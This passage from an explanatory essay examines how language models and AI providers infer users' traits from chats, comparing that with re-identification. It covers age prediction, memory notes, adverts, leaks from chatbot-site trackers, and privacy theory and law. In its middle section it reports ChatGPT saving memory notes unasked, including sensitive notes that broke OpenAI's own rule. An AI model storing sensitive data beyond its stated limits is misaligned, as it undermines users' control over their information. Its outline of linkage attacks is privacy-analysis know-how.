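| Grew up in Northern Ireland | 1 in 100 | 11 | 80% | 44% |
| On placement in a burns unit | 1 in 11 | 1 | 90% | 40% |

Six ordinary guesses can narrow 70 million people down to one, but 60% of the time it is the wrong person. A single wrong guess removes the student from the pool, and the later guesses narrow it to somebody who fits the mistaken description. The attacker can't tell that this has happened, because the list is about as short either way.

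Some guesses also help the attacker more than others. Guessing "woman" removes only 120 of the 1,200 candidates and carries a one in ten risk of excluding the student, so the attacker would do better to leave it out. If the student were a man, a correct guess would cut the pool from 1,200 to 120. Unusual traits narrow the pool most, but a model that assumes the typical answer, as Llama did with women and older people in the ChatGPT histories, will tend to miss them.

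A careful attacker would keep candidates who fail to match on one detail. The search stage of Lermen and colleagues' attack ranks candidates by overall similarity, so someone who matches five of six guesses can still rank near the top, and the model that checks the shortlist can use details that the ranking did not. When Wen and Li replaced true details about the person with plausible false ones in 143 of their invented interviews, the average share of people identified fell from 75% to 34%. Some models treated the contradictions as errors in the transcript and still named the right person.

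In the main test, the right name sometimes appeared in the search results but the model didn't choose it. In 82% of these cases, it named another specific person instead.

In *RAT-Bench*, Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how well guessed traits identify people. They took real combinations of traits from American census records and had a language model write a text around each one, such as a chat with an assistant or a visit to the doctor. In one version, the text only hinted at five traits, such as occupation, state or date of birth. The same model then guessed the traits from the text, and the researchers used Rocher and colleagues' method to estimate, from the correct guesses, the chance of picking out the right person from the whole US population. For 32% of the texts, that chance was above one in five.

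This figure is high partly because Krčo and colleagues chose people whose five traits made them almost unique. They also calculated it from only the correct guesses. A real attacker can't tell which guesses are wrong, so the student's 40% is closer to the attacker's position.

Zheng and colleagues point out that even a correct k of 1 does not mean that anyone on the internet can find the person. No public list records which nursing students in Leeds grew up in Northern Ireland or who is working in the burns unit this month. A stranger with the student's chats might therefore be unable to name the student, but the other students on the placement would recognise the description at once.

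## What do deployed assistants infer about their users, and what do they do with it?

A provider, the company that runs an AI assistant, doesn't need to trace a chat to a person, because it already has the account holder's email address and often a name and payment details. It could also run any of the guessing methods described so far on its users' messages. Researchers who prompt a model to guess people's ages show only that such guesses are possible. It is harder to find out what providers infer, store and act on. The evidence comes from the companies' own descriptions, chat histories donated by users, and recordings of the data that chatbot websites send out.

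### Who looks under 18

Age is the best documented case. In January 2026 OpenAI began rolling out a system that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the estimate depends on how long the account has existed, when the user is active, how usage changes over time and what age the user gave. The help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics the user talks about. For example, someone who asks about algebra homework at five every afternoon is probably a pupil, but could be a tutor.

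The estimate can override the date of birth a user gave at sign-up. If the estimate indicates that the user is a minor, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens and emails the user. The account still works, but it shows no adverts, may lose some features, and restricts content such as graphic violence, sexual or romantic role play, dangerous viral challenges and unhealthy dieting.

Adults placed there by mistake can prove their age to Persona, an outside company, with a live selfie or a photo of an identity document, depending on the country. Persona deletes the image within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate. Still, to correct a guess based on their ordinary behaviour, users have to submit a selfie or an identity document, which identifies them far more reliably than that behaviour does.

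OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the user has verified it, but the option to verify doesn't appear in the settings of accounts that OpenAI already treats as adult. Adults with these accounts who don't want OpenAI to predict their age can only email the company to object.

OpenAI gave no error rate in its January announcement. The Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm reported in *How does ChatGPT know the user's age* (2026) that OpenAI disclosed more about how the system works in October, but on its help page OpenAI still describes the prediction only as "not perfect". TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were stuck in teen mode, though complaints can't show how common the mistake is. OpenAI's finance chief put ChatGPT's weekly users at 800 million in January, according to the trade publication PPC Land (2026). With that many users, even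 a low error rate would affect many people. If nine in ten are adults and the system misjudges 1% of them, about seven million adults will get the teenage version.

OpenAI has chosen to mistake more adults for teenagers so that it catches more teenagers. When its system is unsure or has little information, it defaults to the safer version. We don't know which adults are affected. In Zaman and Garimella's test, Llama treated job hunting and short messages as signs of youth, but OpenAI's model is different and also uses account data.

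The opposite error, mistaking a teenager for an adult, leaves the teenager without the protections. A parent who notices can't correct it, because only the teenager can complete the age check, as OpenAI explains in *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. The protections are also unreliable when the system gets the age right. Fowler (2026) describes tests by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, on accounts linked to a parent in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Testers posing as teenagers talked for up to an hour about harming themselves or hiding an eating disorder, and the parent's account received no alert.

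### What ChatGPT writes down

ChatGPT also saves short notes about its users, called memories, and draws on them in later chats. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 of these notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*. Eighty regular users in Europe and the United States had requested copies of their data from OpenAI and donated them, though 15 of the 80 had no notes.

The researchers searched the message before each note for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and found that users had requested only 84 of the notes, or 4%. ChatGPT created the other 96% without being asked. The 96% figure may be slightly too high, because the search terms given in the paper are English and 60% of the participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain. The search could have missed requests in other languages, such as the German "merk dir das" ("remember this").

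GPT-4o then labelled 28% of the notes as containing personal data, as European law defines it, and 7% as containing especially sensitive data, such as health or religion. About a third of the participants had a note about their health. OpenAI's stated rule was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. About 144 of the 2,050 notes were sensitive, but only 84 notes of any kind followed a request, so at least 60 sensitive notes seem to have broken the rule. These numbers are rough, because GPT-4o's labels agreed with those of two human readers only 74% of the time.

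The most quoted result is that 52% of the notes contained psychological information. This category includes any preference, wish or goal, and nearly three quarters of the psychological notes recorded one of those. Some psychological notes are intimate, such as one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions. Emotions appeared in about 7% of all notes.

Most of the notes record what users said. GPT-4o classified 77% as repeating or paraphrasing the user's own words, 14% as following logically from them, and 9% as having weak or no support. Some of the 9% probably came from uploaded files that GPT-4o did not have access to. The inferences were mostly small. When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT noted that the user likes Nirvana. Another wanted cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels through diet. Dash and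 colleagues also report that 84% of the notes came directly from users' text, but this figure measures the words that the notes share with that text, and a long chat history will contain most common words anyway.

ChatGPT's memory feature can now also refer to earlier chats directly if the user leaves that setting on, so the saved notes are only part of what it carries over. Users can read and delete the notes, but it is much harder for them to check what the assistant has picked up from a year of conversations, or the internal estimates of a user that researchers have read from a model's activations.

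### Choosing an advert

On February 9, 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT with American adults on the free plan and on Go, a cheap paid plan. By August it had launched them in countries including Britain, Brazil and Japan, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). *Ads in ChatGPT* explains what the system uses to choose the adverts.

| Information | Personalisation off | Personalisation on |
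|---|---|---|
| Current conversation | Yes | Yes |
| General location and language | Yes | Yes |
| Adverts the user hid or clicked | No | Yes |
| Past chats and memories | No | Yes, unless the user switches this off separately |

Someone who asks ChatGPT about recipes might see an advert for meal kits. With personalisation on, the advert system can also use ChatGPT's tailored replies, so a saved note that shapes a reply can influence the advert below it. OpenAI describes matching adverts by topic and lets users view the topics behind the adverts they see. It does not mention estimating a user's sex, income or race. Age is the only demographic trait it describes estimating, and it uses the estimate to keep adverts away from minors.

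Advertisers receive totals, such as how many people saw or clicked an advert, but no chats, memories or names. But if a shop aims an advert at conversations about nursing uniforms, anyone who arrives through it has probably been discussing them, and a customer who places an order also gives the shop their name and address. OpenAI promises safeguards against very narrow targeting, which should limit how much a click reveals.

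OpenAI may also receive data from advertisers about what people buy, which it disclosed for the first time in April 2026, according to PPC Land. A purchase can clarify what a chat leaves uncertain. Someone who asks about prams may be writing a novel, but if they buy one, they or someone they know is probably expecting a baby. In the United States, OpenAI says the purpose is to measure and improve how well adverts work. Its *Europe privacy policy* (2026) also allows it to use advertisers' information to choose adverts for people who consent to personalisation. People who refuse can have generic adverts based on the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, or a free version with no adverts and lower limits.

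Adverts do not appear in temporary chats or near conversations about health, mental health or politics. This exclusion limits where adverts appear, but a health detail in a saved note might still help to choose an advert in a later chat about dinner. Whether it can depends on a sentence in OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026): "We don't process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you."

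Read literally, the promise covers only inferences that start from sensitive data, so OpenAI could still infer a sensitive trait from data that is not sensitive, as Kosinski and colleagues did with Facebook Likes. OpenAI does not describe doing this. Its policies also don't define "sensitive", as a WIRED article reposted in Askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users* points out. OpenAI briefly dropped an earlier version of the sentence when it updated the policy in spring 2026. After WIRED asked about the removal, OpenAI called it an error and added a similar sentence.

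Meta uses chats more widely. In October 2025 it announced that, from December, conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, would help choose the posts and adverts people see on Facebook and Instagram. In Meta's example, someone who talks to the assistant about hiking might later see adverts for boots. Meta said it would not use conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation or ethnic origin for adverts, and the change did not initially apply in the European Union, Britain or South Korea. A chat with Meta AI adds to a profile that may already include years of Likes, so Meta may learn less from each message than OpenAI does, but it can use what it learns in far more places.

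In February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep adverts out of its assistant, Claude, and ran Super Bowl commercials mocking adverts in chatbots. The commercials ran the day before OpenAI began testing them, according to Wigington Intelligence's *OpenAI's February 2026 Privacy Policy*. Claude also has a memory feature, so a provider without adverts may still keep notes on its users. But it has one less reason to add to those notes than OpenAI, which PPC Land reports had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026.

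### What outside trackers receive

Users can also lose control of their data through the website around the assistant. For example, OpenAI shares cookie identifiers and email addresses with advertising partners to promote ChatGPT on other sites. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now tracks users for ads by default* reports that the company turned this on by default for free users in spring 2026, and that a spokesperson said it does not share chats. Few people change default settings, and *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a study of chatbot developers' privacy policies, also points to the power of defaults in collecting data.

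Some chatbot sites have sent out parts of users' conversations. In *Penny for Your Prompts*, Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026) audited 42 chatbot sites in May 2026: 25 general ones and 17 for health, law or education. The researchers opened accounts, accepted cookies, asked one harmless question and one that was more personal, and switched between the two conversations. They recorded everything the browser sent and searched it for the prompts, conversation titles and email address.

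| | General chatbots | Health, law and education chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Audited | 25 | 17 |
| Sent conversation titles to trackers | 13 | 8 |
| Sent users' exact prompts | 4 | 5 |
| Sent titles or prompts, and also the email address | 11 | 8 |
| Sent both to the same company | 8 | 7 |

In total, 21 sites sent titles and nine sent prompts. Both totals seem to count iAsk twice, because it appears under education and, for its companion mode, under health.

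The leaks happen because chatbot sites use tracking programs designed for ordinary web pages. Many websites include these programs, which send companies such as Google and Meta the title of each page. On a shop's website the title might be "Men's Running Shoes", but a chatbot site often gives each conversation its own page and uses a summary of the user's question as the title, so the same program reports what the user asked. All nine sites that the researchers examined more closely sent the title when the user returned to an earlier conversation. Some sites exposed the prompt itself. You.com put the whole prompt in the page's web address, where any tracker could read it, and on two sites a Microsoft tool captured the prompt from the text box before the conversation had a title.

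One health chatbot passed on a prompt that began "I've been feeling really anxious and having trouble sleeping lately". AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent the conversation title and the user's email address to Meta and ByteDance in a single request. Many sites scrambled the email address first, but this gives little protection, because a company that already has the address can scramble it in the same way and compare the results.

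A tracker can link such a chat to a person without inferring anything or matching writing styles, because it receives the text and the identifier together, or in separate requests that carry the same cookie. In 15 of the 21 cases, one company received both the text and the identifier, and in eight of those Bekos and colleagues saw a direct link between them. In the other seven, the company would have needed another clue, such as the user's IP address, to connect them.

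The audit shows what the sites sent but not what the recipients did with it. It also covers only two weeks on free web accounts in the eastern United States. ChatGPT had sent titles to Meta, but OpenAI has since removed the trackers responsible, and xAI has done the same for Grok. TheLawGPT, another legal assistant, fixed its leak after the researchers reported it. Claude's site permits connections to 56 outside domains, one of the highest counts, but the researchers did not find it sending titles or prompts. A long list of permitted domains is therefore a poor guide to what a site sends.

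### Do people get different answers?

ChatGPT answers differently depending on the age it infers for a user, which is the purpose of age prediction. An adult whom the system takes for a teenager will have trouble getting it to role-play a love scene. There is weaker evidence that its answers vary with inferred traits such as sex, race or income, which OpenAI does not describe using.

*DAIQ* (2025) found that models attribute a sex or other traits to the author of a question even when the question is neutral. The paper warns that companies could store these guesses in profiles that users can't inspect or correct. Most of the notes that Dash and colleagues examined repeat what users said, so they show little sign of this so far. A guess can also affect an answer without being stored. Llama 2 stopped offering direct flights to Hawaii, though only after researchers had altered its internal estimate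 of the user.

Comparing the answers that different people receive is closer to ordinary use but harder to interpret. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), an audit of companion chatbots in conversations with vulnerable people, found that GPT-4.1 agreed with women's stated beliefs more often than with men's, by 19 percentage points. The researchers call this result exploratory. They could test 518 differences between groups, and about 26 would appear statistically significant by chance even if none were real. The difference between women and men did not pass their stricter test, which accounts for this problem. The women and men may also have expressed different beliefs, in which case the model could have treated them differently without inferring their sex.

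A cleaner experiment keeps the question the same and changes only the hint about who is asking. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four such hints: a first name, a rewording of the question in African American English, earlier chats from members of a group placed before the question, and a note like those in ChatGPT's memory stating that the user was, for example, a Black man. The four methods led to inconsistent conclusions about how models treat the same groups. A study that uses only explicit labels therefore can't show how an assistant treats Black users who never mention their race, and a finding of no bias with one kind of hint may not hold for another.

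Earlier chats are probably the most realistic of these hints, because few people tell an assistant their race but many have a long history with it. They are also the hardest to interpret, since they contain a person's needs and tastes as well as clues to their background. A good assistant should suggest cheaper options to a user who has said that money is tight. But if it has only assumed that the user is poor, the same suggestions may hide options the user could afford, and the user cannot easily tell whether the assistant is relying on a statement or an assumption.

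## Is an inferred attribute as harmful as a re-identified record?

When Sweeney found William Weld's hospital record, she could read his diagnoses and medications as his doctors had recorded them. If a provider infers from a user's chats that they have a low income, it learns much less and may be wrong. But it already knows whose chats they are, and it can act on the guess in its next reply.

The table compares the usual form of re-identification, where an outsider puts a name to a released record, with the usual form of attribute inference, where a provider infers a trait from an account holder's chats.

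| | Re-identified record | Trait inferred from chats |
|---|---|---|
| What someone learns | Everything in the record | One trait at a time, often a broad one such as an age bracket |
| What is uncertain | Whose record it is | Whether the person has the trait |
| Who learns it | An outsider | The provider, and anyone it tells |
| Do they already know the person? | Often not | Yes, as an account holder |
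| Can the person foresee it? | Partly, since they know roughly what the record contains | Hardly, since they don't know which words are clues |
| Can the person contest it? | Yes, if they hear of it | Only if they can see the guess |
| How many people it affects | People in the released data | Potentially every user, and people whom users mention |

Re-identification usually harms an individual more than inference does, because a record is so detailed. A man could humiliate his ex-wife with her psychiatric notes in a way he could not with a guess that she is anxious. However, a model may infer something that the person has told nobody and that no record contains.

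Inference can reach far more people than re-identification. Someone whose record is not in a data release can't be re-identified from it, but a trained model can infer attributes of anyone whose messages it receives. Tech Policy Press' *AI Privacy and the Hidden Architecture of Harm from Inference* warns that companies can use ordinary interactions to build this ability for purposes far removed from those of the interactions. What people share can also expose others, a problem Munch and Mainz discuss in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*. For example, *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) describes a 2009 study that inferred Facebook users' sexual orientation from their friends, which could expose a man who had left it off his own profile.

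### When the guesser already knows the person

Re-identification typically harms someone by letting a stranger find out who they are. An AI provider already knows who a user with a named account is. If it infers her income and tells nobody, no stranger has learned anything about her.

But the provider's guess is also easier to use against her, because the provider chooses what she sees next, while a stranger who learns her income may have no way to use it. The provider's guess is also more likely to be right. Suppose an outsider links anonymous chats to the right person 90% of the time and guesses her income correctly 60% of the time. Ignoring cases where a wrong link happens to give the right income, the outsider gets her income right about 54% of the time. The provider already knows which account the chats belong to, so it is right 60% of the time, and it can guess for every account, not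 only the few an outsider can trace. Removing names from the chats would not protect her from the provider, which has the originals.

Shops were inferring intimate facts about known customers long before chatbots existed. *Predictive privacy* (Mühlhoff, 2021) recounts how it emerged in 2012 that some American retailers were working out which customers were pregnant from what they bought. A shop with a loyalty scheme already knows who holds each card, so it does not need to re-identify anyone. People were shocked that an ordinary shop could discover something so intimate from unrelated purchases.

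### The case that the two are comparable

Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, set out in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), offers one reason to treat the pregnancy guess as a breach. The theory holds that a flow of personal information violates privacy only when it breaks the norms of its setting, so people can share such information without losing privacy.

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, describes each flow of information by five things: its subject, its sender, its recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. When a patient tells a doctor about an infection, the flow is appropriate. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the information is the same but the recipient has changed, and so have the terms, because the patient spoke in confidence.

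Re-identifying a hospital record is a clear breach, because the hospital released the data on the understanding that nobody would attach names. Inference is harder to classify. When a user asks for help with her rent, she sends the provider a message about her landlord, and the provider infers her income, which is a different type of information. Nissenbaum argues that obtaining the first fact properly does not entitle a company to use the second on the same terms, though companies tend to assume it does. In her view, a fitness company that can predict heart disease from a customer's weight and exercise may not treat that prediction as loosely as a step count. She compares this to a fertiliser bomb, which nobody would defend by saying that its ingredients are harmless.

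After several bombings, the American government proposed requiring buyers of large amounts of ammonium nitrate to register. Similarly, society might decide to restrict the use of shopping records because they can reveal a pregnancy.

Nissenbaum's theory is less helpful where norms have not yet formed, as with chatbots, where few people have settled expectations about what may be inferred from their messages. She concedes that it may be impossible to find an established norm for a new technology. She would then ask who gains and who loses, how the practice affects values such as fairness, and whether it serves the purpose of the setting. These are sensible questions, but judged by them, only some inferences will be wrong.

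Under the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff's 2021 definition, a prediction can violate someone's "predictive privacy" even if it is wrong. The violation occurs when someone predicts sensitive information about a person from the data of many other people, against that person's will or without their knowledge, and the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom.

Mühlhoff thinks the problem starts when a company turns a statistic about a population into a judgment about one person, a step he calls crossing the "prediction gap". Suppose that among people who write as a certain user does, 60% have low incomes, 30% have middling ones and 10% have high ones. A company that treats her as poor is guessing that she belongs to the 60%, and she bears the consequences if the guess is wrong. Mühlhoff objects even when the guess is right, because the company has judged her by her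 resemblance to others. His objection goes further than the right to reasonable inferences that some lawyers have proposed. He accepts, however, that society has to weigh predictive privacy against the benefits of prediction, such as those in medicine.

The simplest argument for treating the two as comparable, which depends on neither theory, is that they can have the same consequences for the person. An applicant refused by a bank is no better off if it correctly guessed her income than if it obtained her payslip. Mary, the smoker in Dwork's parable, pays the same higher premium whether her insurer read her record or inferred her habit from her messages. *You Still See Me* (2024) likewise cites the Reddit test by Staab and colleagues as a reason to judge AI systems by the effects of their inferences rather than by whether they identify people.

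### The case that inference is a lesser or different harm

People infer things about each other in every conversation. A shop assistant guesses a customer's age, and a friend hears from someone's voice that she is upset. Nobody could stop doing this, and conversation would be worse if they did. An AI assistant that inferred nothing about its users would also give worse answers.

In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, Jakob Mainz (2022) defends what he calls the Inference Principle, which holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In his example, Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, and Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are failing. Smith didn't know that dialysis implied this and would rather Tom didn't know it, but Tom doesn't seem to have done anything wrong. Mainz thinks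 the same applies when a data scientist uses a computer and large public datasets to infer how his neighbour votes from the truck the neighbour drives.

Rumbold and Wilson (2018), in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, take the opposite view. They argue that people cannot give up a right to privacy by accident, so someone who publishes a fact keeps a right over anything they did not know it revealed and would not have wanted to make public. They discuss Samaritans Radar, an app that a British suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. It scanned the public tweets of people whom a user followed and alerted the user to signs of distress, without telling the tweets' authors. The charity said privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Many Twitter users disagreed, and the charity took the app down for good nine days after launch.

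Rumbold and Wilson's rule seems too strict for Tom, who could hardly avoid his conclusion. But Mainz allows that Tom may have obtained the information by deception if he asked about the dialysis because he knew what it would reveal, and knew that Smith did not. The Inference Principle would then not protect him. This exception matters for chatbots because a provider knows far better than its users what their messages reveal. The exception probably applies if the provider's assistant asks a follow-up question to build an advertising profile, but probably not if it asks to give a better answer.

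Mainz also argues that merely having a thought cannot violate anyone's rights. A person may think racist thoughts, but he violates rights when he discriminates. On this view, many harmful inferences are wrong because the company treats people unfairly, which would be just as wrong if it had known the fact instead of guessing it. This is plausible for a bank that turns away people it takes to be black. It is less convincing for a shop that guesses a teenager is pregnant and sends vouchers for baby clothes to her parents' house, because the harm is that her parents find out. A provider's guess also differs from a thought because the provider can store it, sell it or lose it to a hacker.

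Other specialists also doubt that inference belongs under privacy. In *Two Concepts of Group Privacy*, Loi and Christen (2019) doubt that anyone should have a right not to be the subject of inferences drawn from big data. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) covers artificial records that imitate real ones. Eleven of its 13 experts agreed that attribute disclosure is a meaningful risk only for people whose data went into the dataset, and that objecting to accurate predictions about anyone else requires "a broader ethical framework". A chat user doesn't fit neatly into either group, because she may not have contributed to the model's training, but the guess about her depends on her own messages.

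Uncertainty also gives the person some protection, because a guess about their sexuality is easier to deny than a medical record with their name on it. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) warn against the belief that AI can infer "everything from everything", which leads some scholars to give up on protecting particular kinds of data. They argue that many models only appear to measure what their developers claim, because the developers force a complicated trait to fit whatever data they have. A model that scores "employability" from a video interview may measure little more than how someone talks to a camera. But an employer can reject people just as easily when the score is worthless.

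### The harm of a wrong guess

When an attacker matches a record to the wrong person, re-identification researchers count it as a failed attack, and therefore as evidence that the data are safe. The wrongly named person may still suffer, but the usual measures record only how often wrong matches occur.

When a wrong inference harms someone, it is usually the person the inference is about. Making inferences less accurate can therefore reduce one harm while increasing another. For example, if users hide clues to their income, a company learns less about them but will misjudge more of them if it keeps guessing.

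Mühlhoff distinguishes predictions that are systematically wrong about a group from accurate predictions that reinforce an existing inequality. Llama, for example, makes a systematic error when it tends to infer that women with technical interests are men. Companies have a reason to correct such errors mainly when the errors cost them money. An employer soon notices a bad hire but never finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done. Mühlhoff suggests that companies could ignore the prediction for a random sample of people and see what happens. An employer, for example, would interview some applicants whom the system had rejected.

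The people affected often can't correct the error, because they never see the guess. Even when they can, they may have to reveal more than the company already knew. For example, adults wrongly placed in ChatGPT's teenage version have to send a selfie or an identity document to get out of it.

Mainz finds it strange to say that a false belief about someone violates their privacy. He may be right, since a company that wrongly thinks a woman is poor has not discovered anything about her. Her complaint is more like that of someone who lost a job over a false rumour. But if he is right, a law that protects only secrets would give her no remedy.

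### Which inferences do users accept?

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, showed 18 regular ChatGPT users in the United States what a language model could infer from their own chat histories. Their tool extracted facts from the messages and drew conclusions that went beyond them. For example, it might conclude that a user feels under pressure to work while ill, based on a request to edit a sick note and an offer to finish some work that evening.

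Each participant rated about twelve inferences on five-point scales, for a total of 215. Participants chose half of them, one from each of six categories such as relationships and goals. The tool chose the other half, the inference it had scored as most sensitive in each category. Participants then discussed their ratings in an interview and sketched the limits they would set.

Most of the 18 participants were more curious than upset. Their average comfort with the inferences was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of them gave at least one inference a 1 or 2. Their comfort depended on how surprising an inference was as well as on its content. One woman, seeing the suggestion that she might be socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." Comfort averaged 1.74 for the 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising, which the researchers call the "creepy corner", and 3.17 for the 12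 that people found intrusive but had expected.

Participants rated 166 of the inferences as accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of those, or 9%. They were also uncomfortable with 22 of the about 34 inferences they rated as inaccurate, or roughly two thirds. Some of the errors came from treating the content of a task as information about the user. The tool attributed details of a job advert to the participant who had pasted it in, and it inferred another participant's interest in acting from ideas for a class.

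Comfort also depended on who would use the inference and why.

| Use of the inference | All inferences | About relationships | About interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company improves later chats | 3.75 | 3.11 | 4.17 |
| Advertisers choose adverts | 2.58 | 2.09 | 2.89 |
| Outside tools act on the user's behalf | 2.34 | 2.03 | 2.61 |

People were less comfortable with an advertiser knowing their interests than with the AI company knowing about their relationships. This fits contextual integrity, which treats who receives information, and on what terms, as no less important than the type of information. But each question paired one recipient with one purpose, so the ratings can't show whether people objected to advertisers having the information or to its use for advertising. Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that their participants were fairly young and knew a lot about AI. People willing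 to run their whole chat history through a researcher's tool are probably also more relaxed about privacy than most.

The inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they may differ from any that OpenAI makes. The participants could also see each inference and the messages behind it, and none of the inferences caused anyone a loss. The researchers did not ask about leaked records, so the study can't show which of the two harms people think is worse.

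### A simpler explanation and a missing offer

Suppose a pupil asks an assistant why the sky is blue and mentions a Year 8 science test. The assistant infers that the user is 12 or 13 and answers in simple words, without equations.

Contextual integrity gives no reason to object to this guess about the pupil, because a teacher would do the same, the guess serves the purpose of the question, and nobody else learns of it. The guess also doesn't meet Mühlhoff's 2021 definition, because a simpler explanation hardly affects anyone's well-being or freedom. The shorter definition in Mühlhoff (2023), also titled *Predictive privacy*, does not require a decision to follow, so it could count the guess as a violation if the pupil did not know about it and did not want it. That is a good reason to prefer the 2021 definition.

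A mistake would also do little damage. If the user is really a teacher preparing the lesson, she will notice that the answer is too simple and ask for more detail. The mistake would matter more if the provider stored the guess and used it to restrict her account, because she might not know why her account had changed or how to correct the guess.

In the harmful case, a bank advertises a cheap credit card through an assistant and asks the provider not to show it to people with low incomes. The provider infers income from chats about rent, budgeting and student loans. OpenAI does not describe doing this, but data brokers already sell similar marketing profiles. Nissenbaum mentions one called "Rural everlasting", for older, less educated rural people with low net worth, who may miss out on discounts because of the label.

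Suppose that 300 of 1,000 users have low incomes. The system correctly identifies 180 of them (60%) and wrongly flags 140 of the other 700 (20%). It therefore hides the offer from 320 people, 44% of them by mistake. A real system would probably make more mistakes, given how badly models have done at inferring income.

For the 180, the guess has the same effect as a leaked payslip. They wrote about their rent to get help with a landlord, and the provider used it to decide which financial products to show them. Banks have good reason to ask about income and would have turned many of these people down anyway. But an applicant knows what the bank is asking and can explain her circumstances, which a person who never sees the offer can't do.

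A correct guess can also lead a lender to charge someone more, not just hide an offer from them, and the lender would not regard this as an error. Mühlhoff points out that lenders want profit as well as safe loans, so their systems may learn which customers have few alternatives and will accept a high interest rate.

Keeping adverts out of sensitive conversations would not solve the problem either. *OpenAI's New Business Model* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) questions whether ChatGPT can identify which questions are sensitive. Even if it could, a question about rent would probably not count as sensitive.

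The other 140 people would have been better off if the bank had seen their payslips, which would have shown that they earned enough. They lose the offer because the bank wrongly inferred that their income was too low, and they have no reason to suspect that there ever was an offer.

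## Does privacy law cover attributes that were inferred?

The people who never see the bank's credit card offer can complain under privacy law only if the guess about their income counts as data about them. In the European Union and California it usually does, once a company attaches the guess to someone it can identify. The law is less clear about what the company may then do with the guess. Both legal systems also exempt data that can no longer be traced to anyone, so the purpose of de-identifying data is legal rather than technical, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining de-identification*. Lawmakers wrote the exemptions mainly with linkage attacks in mind.

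### Rules written against linkage

Foley's *Office of Civil Rights Releases Guidance on De-Identification of PHI* summarises the two ways a hospital can de-identify records under the American HIPAA privacy rule. Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier and must have no actual knowledge that the remaining information could identify a patient. Under Expert Determination, a qualified expert uses statistical methods to conclude that the risk of identification is "very small". The rule doesn't cover records that pass either test, so the hospital may share them freely.

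The 18 identifiers include names, email addresses, most dates and most places smaller than a state. The US health department's *Guidance on De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012) states that hospitals have to remove them from free text as well as from tables. In the nursing student's chats, this rule would delete "Leeds" but leave "nursing student" and "burns unit", which did much to narrow the search. An expert could consider such details, but would have to estimate what an attacker might know.

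Neither method limits what a reader may infer. A researcher who concludes from a de-identified record that an unnamed patient drinks heavily has not broken the rule. HIPAA binds only healthcare providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it generally does not apply when people describe their symptoms to an ordinary chatbot.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, and has no list of identifiers. Under Recital 26, an explanatory passage at the start of the regulation, whether someone is identifiable depends on the means "reasonably likely" to be used to identify them, considering cost, time and technology. In 2014 European regulators turned this into three tests. They would treat data as anonymous if nobody could single out a person's record, link two records about the same person, or infer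 a person's traits.

Sweeney re-identified Weld by singling out and linking. The regulators' inference test was much broader, because they defined inference as deducing an attribute with significant probability. Taken literally, that definition would make it hard to publish a table showing that smokers have higher rates of cancer, since an insurer could use it to deduce something about an individual smoker.

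### A legal version of the population baseline

In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published a draft update to the 2014 tests. *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) keeps all three tests but narrows the one on inference. An inference would count against a dataset's anonymity only if it is "specific" and "meaningful". It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person, and meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the dataset, and could not have come from general knowledge or population data.

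The regulators suggest that the data holder check this by removing the person's records from the original data, anonymising the rest in the same way, and seeing whether the inference still works. If it does, the inference came from a population pattern. Francis measures privacy loss in much the same way, and Dwork uses the same comparison to argue that the smoking study did not harm Mary by including her.

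In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank has anonymised records of old loans. The records show that people with a certain combination of traits often fail to repay, and the bank applies this to a new applicant who was never in the data. The conclusion about the applicant is personal data, even though the old records can remain anonymous. In a simpler example, "Connor likes green" is personal data about Connor even if someone only guessed it from the anonymous statement "green is a popular colour".

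The draft therefore lets researchers publish patterns but regulates the guesses companies make about particular people using those patterns. If an AI provider infers from a user's chats that she has a low income and links this to her account, the guess is her personal data under the draft.

A redacted copy of Mary's chats is harder to classify. Her messages about a lighter and a cough would probably fail the comparison, because the guess that she smokes depends on them. But the inference is specific only if the reader can identify her. Under the EDPB's approach, readers can identify her without knowing her name if they can distinguish her from other people in a way that allows them to treat her differently, as an advertising company does when it tracks a device across sites using a code.

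The EDPB took comments on the draft until October 30, 2026. The final version is meant to replace the 2014 opinion, according to Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

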